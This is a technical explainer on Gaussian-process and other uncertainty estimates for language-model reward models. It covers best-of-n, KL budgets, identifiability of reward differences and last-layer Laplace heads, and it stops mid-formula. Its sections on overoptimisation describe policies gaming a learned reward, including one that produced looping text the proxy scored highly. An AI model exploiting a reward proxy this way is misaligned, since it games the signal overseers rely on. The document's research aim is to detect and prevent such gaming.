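# Approximating function-space uncertainty in language-model reward models at scale

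## Why reward models need uncertainty, and what stops an exact Gaussian process from supplying it

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The network learns to give the chosen response the higher score. Its scores then replace human judgement where asking people would be too slow or expensive, especially in the last stages of training a chat model. An ordinary reward model outputs a single score with no estimate of its uncertainty, so the output doesn't show whether the text resembles thousands of training examples or none.

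A Bayesian remedy is to learn a probability distribution over reward functions, so that every score comes with a measure of its uncertainty. The Gaussian process is the standard way to do this for functions of unknown shape. Exact Gaussian processes are unsuited to large language models and large preference datasets, and not only because of memory limits. Engineers therefore choose among approximations that differ in the computing resources they need and the errors they introduce.

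### How developers train and use a reward model

Most reward models have two parts, a backbone and a small head. The backbone is a pretrained language model that turns a prompt x and a response y into a feature vector, typically a thousand or more numbers long. The head turns that vector into the reward r(x, y). Developers often fine-tune the backbone with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains a small addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. With a rank of 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

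The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. It sets the probability that response y beats response y′ to

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses this form of the loss. The gradient of each pair's loss with respect to the gap r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), so pairs that the network ranks wrongly affect training strongly, and pairs it already ranks correctly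 by a wide margin have little effect. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy, which is the language model being improved, generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one without changing any weights. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually keep the policy close to its starting point with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the log of the ratio of their new probability to their old one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) expresses the same idea as a limit, maximising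 the expected learned reward subject to a KL divergence of at most K.

Best-of-n moves away from the starting policy too, and its divergence has a closed form:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking all the responses the policy could give by score. Let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single random sample, u is uniform. For the best of n samples, it has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence grows very slowly with n, from 1.8 nats (the unit under natural logarithms) for 16 samples to 5.9 for a thousand and 10.0 for 60,000. The derivation assumes that no single response carries much probability. A policy that always gives the same answer has a divergence of zero for every n, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*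 (2024) shows that the formula is in general only an upper bound.

### Overoptimisation

Both procedures look for responses with unusually high scores. A response can score unusually high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As the search intensifies, overrated responses make up a larger share of those selected. Past some point, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stops improving or falls. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

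*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case. The prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. After long reinforcement learning, the policy answered with a loop of phrases about ensuring integrity, compliance and "quality and quality". The reward model under optimisation scored this text 7.1, and a larger reference model scored it −0.9. Each model has its own zero point, so the size of the gap means little. The training curves are stronger evidence, because the reward that the policy was optimising rose throughout while the reference score collapsed after a few thousand steps.

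Measuring the effect properly would take an enormous number of human labels, because people would have to judge the outputs at every level of optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, a method most later work has copied. Gao et al. used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The experiment can run for as long as one likes, because scoring more outputs requires no human labels.

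The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α measures the early gain and β the damage. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the unoptimized policy's level at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The formula was proposed after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then held when tested at n = 60,000, so it predicted new results as well as fitting known ones. β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, though less regularly, and below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

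Gao and colleagues' findings on the KL penalty provide much of the reason to seek uncertainty estimates. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so its effect resembled early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. There is still reason to expect a similar result elsewhere, because KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not whether it has moved towards responses that the reward model can score reliably. They also note that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

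They also give separate causes for gold reward falling short of the proxy score and for gold reward declining as the proxy score rises. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting on the proxy selects partly on noise, and the expected gold reward is the proxy score shrunk by a factor of Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). The shrunken score still rises with the proxy, so this kind of noise explains the shortfall but not the decline. They attribute the decline to responses outside the training distribution, where the link between proxy and gold weakens. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The shrinkage formula also implies that an uncertainty estimate is useful here only to the extent that it differs between responses. If the noise variance is the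 same for every response, shrinking the scores doesn't change their ranking, and best-of-n picks the same response as before.

These results date from 2022 and come from models of the GPT-3 series, and the set-up cannot detect a mismatch between the gold model and what people want. The rise under optimisation has also appeared in a more modern test. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons to study how the attainable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They found that it grows roughly as √min(log M, K), for M comparisons and a divergence budget K, with a fit (R²) of 97% to 99%. Taken literally, this means that adding labels helps little, because doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which turns 10,000 comparisons into 10¹⁶. The theory behind the law is stylised, since it treats the rewards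 of different responses as independent and so leaves little room for generalising from one to another. Even as a rough guide, though, the law is a reason to get more out of the existing data, and one way to try is to measure which scores the data support.

### Which uncertainty matters

Two annotators may disagree about a pair of responses because the responses are about equally good. More labels on that pair would confirm the even split but not remove the disagreement, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. If no comparison in the dataset resembles a response, many reward functions can fit the data equally well and still assign that response different rewards. More data would reduce this uncertainty.

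A single Bradley-Terry probability doesn't distinguish between a pair of responses that the model has learned are equally good and a pair it has learned nothing about, because the model outputs 50% for both. A distribution over reward functions does distinguish them. Nearly all plausible functions put the reward difference near 0 for the well-studied pair, whereas for the unfamiliar pair some put it at +5 and others at −5, and the probability is 50% only when averaged over the functions.

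Addressing overoptimisation requires the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Gao and colleagues' experiment shows this because their gold model always marked the response with the higher score as preferred. The labels therefore had no randomness, yet the proxies still diverged from the gold model under optimisation.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention and that the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and its features. If a backbone's features contain no information about whether a claim is true, annotators who reward accuracy will appear to choose at random. Some error also belongs to neither category. A proxy of 3 million parameters probably cannot reproduce a gold function of 6 billion however much data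 it gets, and a distribution over functions that are all too simple cannot represent that shortfall.

### What a Gaussian process would provide

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Its defining property, as Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, state it, is that the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients specify it: a mean function, which is usually zero, and a kernel k(z, z′), which gives the covariance between the values at inputs z and z′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

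k(z, z′) = v · exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where v is the prior variance and ℓ the distance over which the function changes appreciably. Under this kernel, responses with similar feature vectors have strongly correlated rewards and distant ones have almost independent rewards.

Suppose for a moment that annotators gave numerical scores t₁, …, tₙ with Gaussian noise of variance s². Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between all training inputs, and k* the vector of kernel values between a new input z* and the training inputs. The distribution over functions after seeing the data, the posterior, is again a GP, and for the new input it gives

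mean: k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ t

variance: k(z*, z*) − k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k*

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores, and the variance is the prior variance minus the part explained by the data. Take one training point with score 2, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. A new response with correlation 0.9 to the training point gets a mean of 1.64 and a variance of 0.26. With correlation 0.1, the mean is 0.18 and the variance is 0.99, almost the prior variance. The looping text about quality should likewise have got an unremarkable mean and a wide error bar, provided that the features placed it far from the training data.

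Most Bayesian work on neural networks instead puts the distribution over weights. The posterior over weights implies a distribution over functions, but the two can look quite different. In LoRA, for example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product BA unchanged, so the network computes the same reward for every input. Spreading the weight distribution along that direction adds no uncertainty about any reward. In other directions, a tiny change in the weights may greatly change the rewards of unfamiliar responses. Someone choosing among candidate responses needs the means and covariances of their rewards, which is what function-space uncertainty refers to, so we should judge a distribution over weights by the reward functions it produces.

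### The cost of the exact version

The matrix K has n² entries, each taking 8 bytes in standard double precision. Cholesky factorisation, the usual way to solve linear systems with K, takes about n³/3 operations. *RewardUQ* uses preference datasets of about 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated. The figures below count each comparison as one data point and assume a processor that sustains ten trillion double-precision operations a second.

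| Comparisons | Memory for K | One factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 31 GB | 8 seconds |
| 273,000 | 596 GB | 11 minutes |
| 26 million | 5.4 petabytes | 19 years |

A matrix over individual responses instead of comparisons would have up to twice as many rows and need up to four times the memory. Fitting the kernel's settings also takes many factorisations, so the times given are lower bounds.

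An exact GP is therefore feasible for tens of thousands of comparisons on frozen features, which the developer computes by running the backbone once over the dataset, then stores and never updates. Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019) report in *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points* that with fewer than 35,000 points, an exact GP fits on a single 32 GB graphics processor and trains in under a minute. For larger datasets, their method replaces the factorisation with repeated matrix multiplications, computing K in slices and discarding each slice after use, so that memory grows with n instead of n². Using eight processors, they trained on 1.3 million points in 72 minutes, then spent 3.4 hours on computations that make later predictions fast.

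That result weakens the memory argument, but it does not make exact inference practical for the largest datasets, because the work per multiplication still grows with the square of n. Based on that growth alone, the preparation step for 26 million comparisons would take the same eight processors about eight weeks. This estimate does not account for the size of each input, which was nine features for the 1.3 million points but is a thousand or more for a language model's vectors.

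Across twelve regression datasets, the exact GP had the lowest prediction error on ten. But on seven, at least one of two approximate GPs beat it on the log likelihood of held-out data, a score that depends on the predicted variances as well as the means. The minimum noise level that Wang and colleagues imposed to keep the largest problem stable may explain part of this, but the result is still a reason not to assume that an exact GP is well calibrated. On three datasets, an exact GP trained on less than a quarter of the data had lower error than approximations trained on all of it, so an exact GP on a random subset of the comparisons is a respectable baseline.

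### Obstacles that more hardware would not remove

The formulas for the posterior assumed numerical scores with Gaussian noise, but preference data consist of choices, and the Bradley-Terry likelihood of a choice is a sigmoid. The product of a Gaussian prior and these sigmoids is not Gaussian, so the posterior mean and variance no longer have closed forms. Benavoli and Azzimonti list four families of methods for handling this: the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior; expectation propagation; methods that minimise a KL divergence to the true posterior; and Monte Carlo sampling. If the closely related probit curve replaces the sigmoid, the posterior is a known distribution, a skewed relative of the GP, which can be sampled exactly.

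*Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) compares the exact posterior with the most common repair, a Gaussian approximation, in this case Laplace's. The test uses a one-dimensional function and seven comparisons, with the same prior for both. At one of the inputs, x = 0.19, the approximation heavily underestimates both the mean and the range of plausible values. A comparison shows that one value exceeds another but doesn't limit the difference, so the posterior has a long tail on one side, and a symmetric bell curve centred at the peak cuts that tail off. This example is much simpler than a reward model, so it doesn't show how large the error would be there. It does show that a preference GP with a Gaussian posterior is an approximation at every dataset size, including sizes that fit in memory.

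A GP also needs a valid covariance function, or kernel, and nobody has a ready-made one for the quality of text. Similarity of spelling is unsuitable because "the dose is safe" and "the dose is not safe" differ by only one word. In practice, builders compute the kernel from the backbone's feature vectors, so the uncertainty depends on which responses have similar features. If a bizarre response has the same features as a normal one, the GP wrongly assigns it low variance, even when inference is exact.

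Fine-tuning also changes the backbone's weights at every step, which shifts all those feature vectors and therefore every entry of K. Keeping the posterior exact would require new forward passes over the whole dataset and a new solution after each update. Freezing the backbone avoids this problem but can reduce quality. *RewardUQ* found that methods on frozen features did worse than fine-tuned ones when the backbone was a general-purpose language model, and much better when it had already been trained as a reward model.

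### Five ways to approximate

A last-layer Gaussian process keeps the backbone fixed and puts a Gaussian distribution on the head's weights, which replaces the n × n matrix with one whose size depends on the length of the feature vector. A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much each layer can stretch its input, so that distances between features stay informative, and ends the network with an approximate GP built from random features. A Laplace approximation over LoRA weights fits a Gaussian around the trained additions to the backbone, wide where the loss is flat and narrow where it curves, and converts that Gaussian into a variance for each reward. An ensemble trains several reward models, or several heads or LoRA additions on a shared backbone, and uses the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty. An epistemic network gives a single model an extra random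 input, the epistemic index, and each value selects a different plausible reward function.

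## Deciding what the uncertainty is about: rewards or reward differences

All five methods can estimate a standard deviation for the reward of a single response. For a model trained on preferences, part of that standard deviation is arbitrary, because comparisons between responses don't show the overall level of the rewards for a prompt. Before choosing a method, a builder has to decide whether to measure uncertainty about rewards or about reward differences.

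### What comparisons leave undetermined

The arbitrary zero point of a reward model is a separate one for each prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. Take any function s(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to every reward:

[r(x, y) + s(x)] − [r(x, y′) + s(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

A dataset with 60,000 distinct prompts therefore leaves 60,000 reward levels undetermined, one for each prompt, and collecting more labels on those prompts does not help. The levels depend on the random initialisation and the regularisation, so two training runs can produce different ones.

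Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that preference labels constrain only the difference between two rewards, which causes trouble for ensembles. Suppose one member scores a pair of responses (5, 4) and another scores it (1, 0). Both score the first response 1 higher, which implies a 73% chance that it is preferred. The standard deviation across members is 2.83 for each response's reward but 0 for the difference, so the members agree completely on what the labels can determine.

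In that example, the spurious spread does not affect the ranking because both responses get the same error bar. But when the members disagree, the arbitrary level can decide which response wins. In the table, a system picks the response with the highest mean minus one standard deviation. The table's lower half repeats the upper half with 4 subtracted from both of member A's scores, which does not change any preference probability.

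| Scores | Response | Member A | Member B | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | y | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.17 |
| Original | y′ | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.41 | 1.59 |
| A lowered by 4 | y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A lowered by 4 | y′ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | −0.41 |

The winner changes from y′ to y. Scoring each response by the lowest reward any member gives it causes the same reversal. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and the median meaningless when members learn different reward levels.

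A Gaussian process has the same problem, though it is harder to see. If the rewards of two responses to one prompt each have prior variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their sum has variance 3.6, their difference has variance 0.4, and the sum and difference are independent. Labels on the pair depend only on the difference, so they provide no information about the sum. Each reward is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, so its prior variance is (3.6 + 0.4)/4 = 1. Unlimited labels would determine the difference exactly but reduce the variance of each reward only to 3.6/4 = 0.9.

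Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, conclude that uncertainty about a single reward is ill-posed, and that it is hard even to assign a prior to one. This is slightly too strong, because one can write down a prior and obtain a proper posterior, as the example does. However, these labels never correct the part of the prior that concerns the level.

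### The variance of a difference

Write k(y, y′) for the posterior covariance between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The variance of their difference is

Var[r(y) − r(y′)] = k(y, y) + k(y′, y′) − 2k(y, y′).

For the ensemble members that scored (5, 4) and (1, 0), the variance of the reward difference is 8 + 8 − 16 = 0. Adding an independent uncertain level with variance t to both rewards would add t to each variance and to the covariance between the rewards. Since t + t − 2t = 0, the variance of the difference would not change.

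Many systems ignore the covariance between the two rewards. *RewardUQ* builds an interval r ± β·u around each response's reward separately, where u is the standard deviation and β a scaling factor. It then bounds the preference probability using the top of one interval and the bottom of the other. With β = 1, the bounds would be 1% and 99.9% in the example where both members agreed on 73%. This method adds the two half-widths, which is right only if the rewards have a correlation of −1. If two responses have equal standard deviations u and a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.45u, but the separate intervals allow for 2u. The bounds are conservative, but they make reliable rankings of similar responses look uncertain, which affects any metric that counts overlapping intervals.

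### Which uses need only differences

Best-of-n compares responses to one prompt, so s(x) raises or lowers all the candidates together. The same holds for reinforcement learning methods that score each response against others from the same prompt. For K responses, Xu and colleagues write the advantage of response i, which is the signal that makes it more or less probable, as

Aᵢ = r(x, yᵢ) − (average reward of the other K − 1) = (1/(K − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ [r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ)].

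Only reward differences appear on the right-hand side. Even when the objective is to maximise expected reward, s(x) doesn't change which policy is best, because it adds a term that the policy cannot influence. The variance formula also extends to advantages, which are weighted sums of rewards. A sum with weights wᵢ has variance Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ·k(yᵢ, yⱼ), and uncertainty about s(x) contributes nothing to it when the weights sum to zero.

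Reward levels matter when a system compares scores across prompts, for instance by discarding every response below a fixed threshold or sending the lowest-scoring prompts for more labelling. They also matter when a best-of-n system penalises uncertainty by subtracting the standard deviation of each individual reward. This penalty can cause the reversal in the table, which does not affect best-of-n without the penalty.

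### Removing the arbitrary level

The cheapest repair is a centring term in the training loss. Eisenstein and colleagues penalise the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair,

η · [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²,

with a small coefficient η. Shifting (5, 4) down by 4.5 gives (0.5, −0.5), which has a sum of zero and the same difference. Shifting (1, 0) down by 0.5 gives the same two numbers, so the false disagreement disappears. Their printed formula adds the term to an objective that training maximises, which would push the sums away from zero. *RewardUQ* has the sign an implementer needs, with the term added to a loss, and describes centring as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

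Centring takes almost no computation, but it has drawbacks. If the data compare three responses to a prompt in all three possible pairs, the two rewards in every pair can sum to zero only if all three rewards are zero, so a large η shrinks real differences. The term also acts only on training pairs, so ensemble members may still disagree on the level for a new prompt. Reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as toxicity ratings, don't need centring, because those labels already fix the level.

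Another option is to choose a reference response y₀ for each prompt, perhaps one from the starting policy, and use the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) as the score. Its variance follows from the formula above. In an ensemble, each member subtracts its own score for y₀ before the spread is computed. This works on new prompts without retraining, but it requires generating and scoring one more response per prompt. The choice of reference affects the result, since responses that resemble y₀ get small error bars and y₀ itself gets none. Averaging over several references reduces this effect, and the group average in the advantage formula does so with samples the policy has already produced.

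Xu and colleagues go further and replace the single-response reward with a pairwise preference model, which reads the prompt and both responses as one input and outputs the estimated reward difference. With unlimited data, the correct output is unique for any input the data cover. Training is therefore an ordinary classification problem to which standard uncertainty methods apply, and they attach an SNGP head.

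Xu and colleagues' model has to score K(K − 1) ordered pairs for a group of K responses, which is 12 pairs for the groups of four in their experiments and 4,032 for a group of 64. Each input also contains two responses instead of one. Because the model may be biased towards whichever response comes first, they train on both orders and combine the outputs for both at prediction time. The outputs can also rank a above b, b above c and c above a, which no reward function allows. Xu and colleagues see it as an advantage that their model doesn't assume Bradley-Terry, since human preferences may not follow it, but this also means the model doesn't provide a distribution over reward functions.

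This argument rules out the variance of a single reward as a measure of ignorance, but it does not rule out models that score one response at a time. A Gaussian process over r(x, y) gives a well-defined variance for every reward difference if the builder keeps the covariances between rewards. For best-of-n with many candidates, this takes much less computation than scoring every pair.

### Heads that output a mean and a variance

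A reward model can also output its own error bar. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give the head two outputs, a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation τ, and treat the reward as a random draw from that Gaussian. The probability that y beats y′ is then the average of σ(z) over

z ~ N(μ − μ′, τ² + τ′²),

which they estimate by sampling. This adds one output to the network and needs no extra labels or models.

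The variance learned in this way describes noise in the labels. The model assumes a fresh draw for every comparison, so if annotators keep disagreeing about a response, the right value of τ is as large after a million labels as after a hundred, whereas epistemic uncertainty would have shrunk. The loss also does not make τ grow for unfamiliar text. There, τ is another output of a single trained network, extrapolated in the same way as the mean. *RewardUQ* leaves such heads out of its comparison for a related reason. In the standard model, the reward function is fixed but unknown, so all uncertainty about it is epistemic, and the Bradley-Terry probability already accounts for the randomness of the labels.

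The training dynamics support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues show that, because the sigmoid is concave above zero and convex below it, a smaller τ raises the likelihood of a pair the model ranks correctly, and a larger τ raises the likelihood of a pair it ranks wrongly. The variance head therefore learns where the training labels contradict the model's ranking. An ideal variance head would have detected almost nothing in the noise-free labels of Gao and colleagues, so it could not have warned of the overoptimisation that followed.

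Pairwise data may not even determine the noise. A mean difference of 3 with a combined standard deviation of 4.5 predicts about a 73% preference, and so does a difference of 1 with no noise at all. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, analyse this for a version of the head that uses the normal cumulative distribution function Φ:

P(y beats y′) = Φ((μ − μ′) / √(τ² + τ′²)).

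They prove that adding a constant to all the means, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every probability unchanged. By the same algebra, each prompt can have its own constant and multiplier, so comparisons within prompts cannot show that rewards are noisier for one prompt than for another. The multiplication result is exact only for this formula. Sun and colleagues' sigmoid adds noise of a fixed size, which sets a scale for the means and standard deviations.

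Fang and colleagues restore identifiability with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold a and a high threshold b. Let p and q be the probabilities of passing each threshold. Then

τ = (b − a) / (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)) and μ = a + τ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With thresholds of −1 and 1, if a response passes the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one half the time, its reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2. In simulations with known means and variances, a model trained with these anchor labels recovered both, while a model trained only on preferences did not.

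On real preference data, the plain mean-variance head performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and the head's means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Anchors weakened the correlation and usually improved accuracy. With a 3-billion-parameter backbone trained on the MultiPref dataset, the head with anchor labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, compared with 71.7% for the Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley-Terry model was slightly more accurate, at 59.3% to 58.2%.

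Some of the gain may come from the extra supervision, because the baselines learned nothing from the stronger model that supplied the anchors. The proof also assumes that anchor labels come from the same noisy judgements as the preferences. In one variant, Fang and colleagues make the labels by thresholding the scores of an existing reward model. That model gives a response the same score every time, so it is unclear whose noise the learned variance measures.

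They justify such heads by pointing to disagreement between people, not to missing data. A Bradley-Terry model can represent a split vote only by moving the two rewards closer together, so it can't distinguish two equally bland answers from an answer that half the annotators love and half hate. Modeling the variance makes this distinction possible, which is useful because a cautious system may want to avoid the divisive answer. In their best-of-n tests, ranking responses by a low quantile of the reward distribution produced better gold scores than ranking by a higher one.

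Sun and colleagues also claim that their model detects unfamiliar inputs. For this, they measure uncertainty as the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses, rather than using τ directly. They calculate overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for well-separated ones. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, this uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as a measure of label noise should. It was also higher on mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on ordinary chat, while the spread of a five-model ensemble hardly changed.

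The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. Overlap rises whenever the means bunch together, even if τ carries no information about unfamiliarity. The measure also compares rewards across prompts, although the data don't determine the relative reward levels of different prompts. Worse, overlap falls when a response has an extreme mean. If every τ is 1, a response scoring 4 above another overlaps with it by only 0.14. Overoptimisation produces unusually high scores, and this measure tends to count them as certain.

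The method still did well in reinforcement learning. Penalising the overlap gave the policy a best win rate of 54.7% against GPT-4o's answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary reward model and 50.3% for the best ensemble variant. Penalising τ itself worked less well.

One way to separate noise from epistemic uncertainty is to train several mean-variance heads, or to put a posterior over the weights of one. The average of τ² + τ′² across the heads or posterior samples estimates the noise in a comparison, and the variance of μ − μ′ across them estimates the epistemic uncertainty about the reward difference.

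## Fitting a Gaussian process to the last layer

A posterior over the weights takes the least compute when it covers only the head. If the head is linear and the backbone is frozen, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and finding the posterior requires fitting one logistic regression and computing one matrix. The result is a Gaussian process whose kernel comes from the backbone. *RewardUQ* calls this model a Bayesian linear head.

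### From features to a variance

The developer first runs the frozen backbone over both responses in every comparison and stores the feature vectors, z⁺ for the preferred response and z⁻ for the rejected one, each of length d. The head assigns the reward r = θᵀz, so the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two vectors:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(θᵀΔ), with Δ = z⁺ − z⁻.

A Gaussian prior, θ ~ N(0, λ⁻¹I), gives each weight a variance of 1/λ before any data arrive. The most probable weights after seeing the data, θ̂, minimise

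Σ −log σ(θᵀΔ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

which is logistic regression with a quadratic penalty. This objective is convex, so it has a single minimum that any standard optimiser can find.

The Laplace approximation to the posterior over θ is a Gaussian centred on θ̂, whose covariance is the inverse of the objective's curvature there. The second derivative of −log σ(g) is the slope of the sigmoid, σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), so the curvature matrix is

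H = λI + Σ w·ΔΔᵀ, with w = σ(θ̂ᵀΔ)(1 − σ(θ̂ᵀΔ)).

The reward for a new response with features z then has mean θ̂ᵀz and variance zᵀH⁻¹z. The difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt has variance (z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′). Best-of-n needs this second variance, which takes hardly any more computation than the first.

Suppose that d = 2, λ = 1 and the data contain 100 comparisons, in all of which the two responses differ by 1 in the first feature and by nothing in the second. Annotators prefer the response with the larger first feature 73 times. The fitted weight on that feature is about 0.95, so w is about 0.2 for every comparison, and

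H = diag(1 + 100 × 0.2, 1) = diag(21, 1).

The standard deviation of the reward is 1/√21 ≈ 0.22 per unit of the first feature and 1 per unit of the second. The data reduced the uncertainty only along the first feature, the direction that annotators compared, so the second keeps its prior standard deviation.

In directions that the data don't cover, λ alone determines the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* averages the loss over the n comparisons in its training objective but sums it in its formula for H, so anyone who uses both has to replace λ with nλ in H. Otherwise, with 62,000 comparisons, the standard deviation in uncovered directions is about 250 times too large. One way to choose λ is to maximise the Laplace estimate of the log marginal likelihood, which is the log-likelihood at θ̂ minus (λ/2)‖θ̂‖², plus (d/2)·log λ, minus half the log determinant of H.

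### The kernel behind the linear head

The prior over weights implies a prior over rewards. For two responses with features z and z′, the prior covariance of the rewards is

k(z, z′) = zᵀz′/λ.

Any finite set of rewards is a linear function of the Gaussian vector θ, so the rewards are jointly Gaussian and the head is a Gaussian process (GP) with a linear kernel. A standard matrix identity shows that zᵀH⁻¹z equals the posterior variance formula for a GP with numerical scores, if each comparison is treated as a measurement of a reward difference with noise variance 1/w. A comparison with w = 0.2 is therefore as informative as a direct measurement with noise variance 5. In the example, the GP formula gives 1 − 100/105 = 1/21, as before. The GP formula inverts an n × n matrix, while zᵀH⁻¹z uses the inverse of the d × d matrix H.

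A linear kernel can represent only rewards that change at a constant rate along each direction in feature space. This limits how well an uncertainty penalty can prevent overoptimisation. If two responses differ by t in the first feature of the example, the expected reward difference is 0.95t and its standard deviation is 0.22t, so their ratio is the same at every distance. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.73t, which still grows with t. Only a penalty of more than about 4.3 standard deviations would stop a policy from gaining by increasing this feature, and a penalty that large would reverse the preference even within the training data. Many language models rescale the final feature vector to a roughly fixed length, which limits t in practice.

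With a squared-exponential kernel on the same features, the mean instead returns to its prior value far from the training data and the variance rises to the prior variance, so even a modest uncertainty penalty eventually discourages extrapolation. But this kernel again requires an n × n matrix, and the usual ways to avoid it are inducing points and random features.

Inducing points are a set of M artificial inputs, with M much smaller than n, that summarise the data. They reduce the work to about n·M² operations, as Lorsung (2021) explains in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*. Random Fourier features replace z with D cosines,

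φ(z) = √(2/D) · cos(Wz + b),

where the developer draws W and b at random once and never trains them. The product φ(z)ᵀφ(z′) approximates the kernel, and the approximation improves as D grows. The rest of the procedure stays the same, with φ(z⁺) − φ(z⁻) in place of Δ. Both methods need a length scale ℓ. If ℓ is too short, almost every new response looks unfamiliar, and if it is too long, the function is nearly flat or linear across the data.

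### Cost

Large backbones often have feature vectors of length 4,096. H then has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 MB in single precision, regardless of the number of comparisons. Computing the variance zᵀH⁻¹z from a stored inverse takes about 17 million multiply-adds per response. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 8 billion multiply-adds that a backbone with 8 billion parameters performs for a single token.

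Building H takes n·d² multiply-adds. On the processor assumed earlier, that is about 0.2 seconds for 62,000 comparisons and a minute and a half for 26 million. An exact GP would take 19 years for the 26 million. Running the backbone over the dataset takes far more compute than either step on H. Storing only the feature differences for 26 million comparisons takes 426 GB in single precision.

For a group of candidates, the system can factorise H as LLᵀ and compute v = L⁻¹z once for each response. The covariance between two rewards is then the dot product of their v vectors, so the system can get the variance of every reward difference from these vectors without evaluating each pair separately.

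### Dropping the weights

The weights w depend on θ̂, so refitting the head changes every term in H. This is inconvenient in active learning, where a system repeatedly chooses comparisons for labelling and refits the model. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use the weights in the theoretical version of their algorithm but drop them in the practical version. The matrix becomes

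V = λI + Σ ΔΔᵀ,

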